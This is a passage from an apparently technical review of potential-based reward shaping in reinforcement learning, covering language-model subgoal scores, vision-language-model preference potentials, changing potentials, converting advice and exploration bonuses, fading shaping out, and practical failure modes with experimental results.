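γΦ(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t, g_t)

Anyone who wants to use the system should check whether the latest version of the paper and the released code already do this.

With the correction, the agent loses reward when it completes a subgoal, because its potential falls from nearly 1 to 0.1 on that step. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the score avoids this, since the potential then rises from nearly 1 to 1.1. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, use a potential that counts subgoals like this. They prove that a potential may depend on all the states the agent has visited so far, provided that the shaping term is still γΦ(next history) − Φ(current history). With subgoals chosen by people, their agents learned faster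 than those trained with the other methods they tried.

A language model may also give the same state different scores on two calls. The code should score each state once, store the score, and use it first as the "next" potential and then, one step later, as the "current" one. The scores then cancel even if they are noisy. Storing them also reduces the calls needed for the corrected formula from two per step to about one.

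There is little evidence yet that the scores help an agent learn. Hounwanou and colleagues' hardware was too slow for two calls per step, so they switched shaping off in their DoorKey experiment and tested only the subgoals. After 30,000 steps, agents with subgoals succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 28.1% for ordinary PPO agents, but each figure comes from three seeds and the intervals overlap.

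The subgoals didn't advance in any of these runs. The planner wrote instructions such as "Turn left to face east again", while the completion check looked for phrases such as "unlock the door". The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the potential would have helped. In a separate test on 20 MiniGrid tasks, the plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals that people had listed and added about five unnecessary ones per plan.

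### Learning a potential from images

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, did train agents with a model-supplied potential. Their method gives a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, two pictures of the robot's surroundings and a short description of the goal. The model judges which picture is closer to the goal. A second, smaller model learns a score r from many such judgements, assuming that picture i wins against picture j with probability

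exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

The code maps r to the range from 0 to 1, multiplies it by 0.9 and uses the result as the potential, except at the end of an episode, where the potential is zero. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so a potential below 0.9 keeps the shaped reward for reaching it positive.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on seven simulated robot-arm tasks with five training runs each. To measure how accurate the model's judgements were, they also collected 100 images per task from successful runs and had the model compare every pair in both orders. Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time.

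| Task | Correct judgements | Learning compared with the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster |
| Switch on a light | 60.4% | Faster |

On the first four tasks, the model chose the second picture at least 80% of the time, regardless of the order of the pictures. On the button task, agents still learned faster than with a dense reward written by people.

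An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, adds the learned score directly to the sparse reward instead of using it as a potential. It helped about as much as the potential-based method on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light tasks. We would expect this difference from the theorem.

Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave correct judgements at a chosen rate, and ran the door task 20 times at each rate. Clear gains began at 60% correct. Below 50%, agents tended to start more slowly than agents trained with the sparse reward, but even those that received only wrong judgements eventually did better than the sparse-reward agents. They suggest that any shaping may improve exploration somewhat. If so, part of the gain on the other tasks may not depend on the accuracy of the vision-language model's judgements.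 Training with a random potential would help to separate the effect of shaping itself from the effect of accurate judgements.

### Potentials that change during training

The potential in the image-based method changes whenever new judgements arrive. This doesn't necessarily break the guarantee. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a potential may change over time if the shaping term is

γΦ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t)

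where each potential is the one in force when the agent arrived in that state. Recalculating the current state's potential after an update would leave a difference behind, just as a change of subgoal does. This is another reason to store the number.

Some algorithms store old steps and learn from them repeatedly. If the potential changes in the meantime, some stored rewards will be based on the old version and some on the new one. Müller and Kudenko recalculate all stored shaping rewards after each update so that they all use the same potential.

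A changing potential can still slow learning. The agent's estimates contain −Φ from earlier training, so they become outdated when Φ changes. In their 2025 paper, Müller and Kudenko leave open how to change a potential without losing much of what the agent has learned. Bahrpeyma also lists as unresolved how the speed of such changes relates to the stability of learning. A simple precaution is to change Φ rarely and only between episodes.

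### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Advice often comes as a reward for particular actions. As Behboudian and colleagues showed, Harutyunyan and colleagues' method of learning a potential Φ(s, a) from such advice can change the best policy. Its update rule helps to explain why. Learning stops when

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice, so once the potential has converged, the shaping term equals the original advice. The guarantee then holds only if the agent adds back the current value of Φ(s, a), not its initial value of zero, when it chooses an action.

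Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method never reached the best policy, even with more exploration, but the corrected method did. With good advice, however, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice keeps lowering Φ, so the agent adds back a lower amount than earlier shaping rewards had used, which discourages the actions that the advice recommends.

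*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts exploration bonuses differently. The agent collects the bonuses as usual, and a penalty on the last step cancels them all, as Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. Discounting makes this penalty very large in a long episode. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, cancelling bonuses with a discounted total of 1 takes a final penalty of about 23,000 (1/0.99^1000).

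Forbes and colleagues tried this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent rarely finds any reward by chance. The converted bonuses never led to any game reward, though the researchers ran each version only once. A potential that the designer writes directly avoids this problem, because the final step subtracts only the potential of the last state.

### Fading the shaping out

A reviewer can also leave the generated bonuses as they are and reduce them to zero during training. The agent then finishes training on the task reward alone, so the bonuses don't have to be a difference of potentials.

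In Behboudian and colleagues' version, the agent learns one set of values from the task reward and another from the advice, and it picks the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Φ has a minus sign because it accumulates the negative of the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. The method found the best policy on the four-square grid whether the advice was good or bad, and good advice sped up learning on a larger grid and on a pole-balancing task.

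Someone still has to choose C. On the four-square grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried several values for each kind of advice, then used 50 for good advice and 5 for bad advice. A reviewer with a newly generated reward function doesn't know in advance whether its advice is good or bad.

A bonus can also be faded out too early. Forbes and colleagues reduced an exploration bonus to zero halfway through training on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. They ended with lower scores than agents that kept the full bonus, though over 20 runs the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059).

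Forbes and colleagues' own method keeps the bonus and corrects it only where it would change which action is best. A version that introduces these corrections gradually scored higher than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038). The method relies on the agent's own estimates of which action is best, so its guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

The same risk applies to DoorKey. If an agent has learned to walk in circles, removing the bonus leaves it with a sparse reward that it has never received. Fading is a better choice if the agent succeeds fairly often before the bonus disappears, and the success rate should be logged throughout.

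### When the repair doesn't help

A correct potential-based term can still fail in practice. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. An agent that needs ten million steps to find the best policy won't find it in a training run limited to one million.

A good potential can also fail if the agent starts with unsuitable value estimates. In their 2025 paper, Müller and Kudenko gave agents on a 25 by 25 grid the ideal potential, which equals the highest return available from each state. Agents whose estimates all started at zero learned the task quickly, but agents whose estimates all started at 1 or −1 still hadn't learned it after 100,000 steps.

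If every estimate starts at Q₀, the first update raises the agent's estimate for an action only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. Estimates therefore fall even for good actions if Q₀ is too high, and rise for bad actions if it is too low, which leads the agent to repeat them.

Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state can correct the mismatch. A constant of b / (γ − 1) raises the shaped reward by b on each step between non-final states. In *Mountain Car*, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill and receives a reward of −1 per step, agents learned best with b = 1, which cancels that penalty.

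However, the constant reappears when the episode ends. With γ = 0.95 and b = 1, it lowers every potential by b/(1 − γ) = 20, so any ending adds an extra reward of 20. On the grid, some agents kept returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an episode. Reaching the goal was still the best policy, but those agents never learned it.

Small steps forward can even earn a negative reward. If the potential is positive, an improvement δ earns a positive shaping reward only if

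δ > Φ(s)(1 − γ) / γ

With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, raising the potential by 0.005 still gives a slightly negative shaping reward. A reviewer might mistake this for a reversed sign, so it is better to compare discounted totals than individual steps. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially, so that the smallest improvement that earns a positive reward is the same in every state.

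Some preferences can't be written as a difference of potentials. Correct shaping adds the same total reward whether a robot slides a glass gently across a table or shoves it, because both attempts start in the same state. If the task reward favours the shove, the shaped reward will too. The same applies to preferences about motor torque, smooth movement and using the handle to open a cabinet. These requirements have to go into the task reward or into separate constraints.
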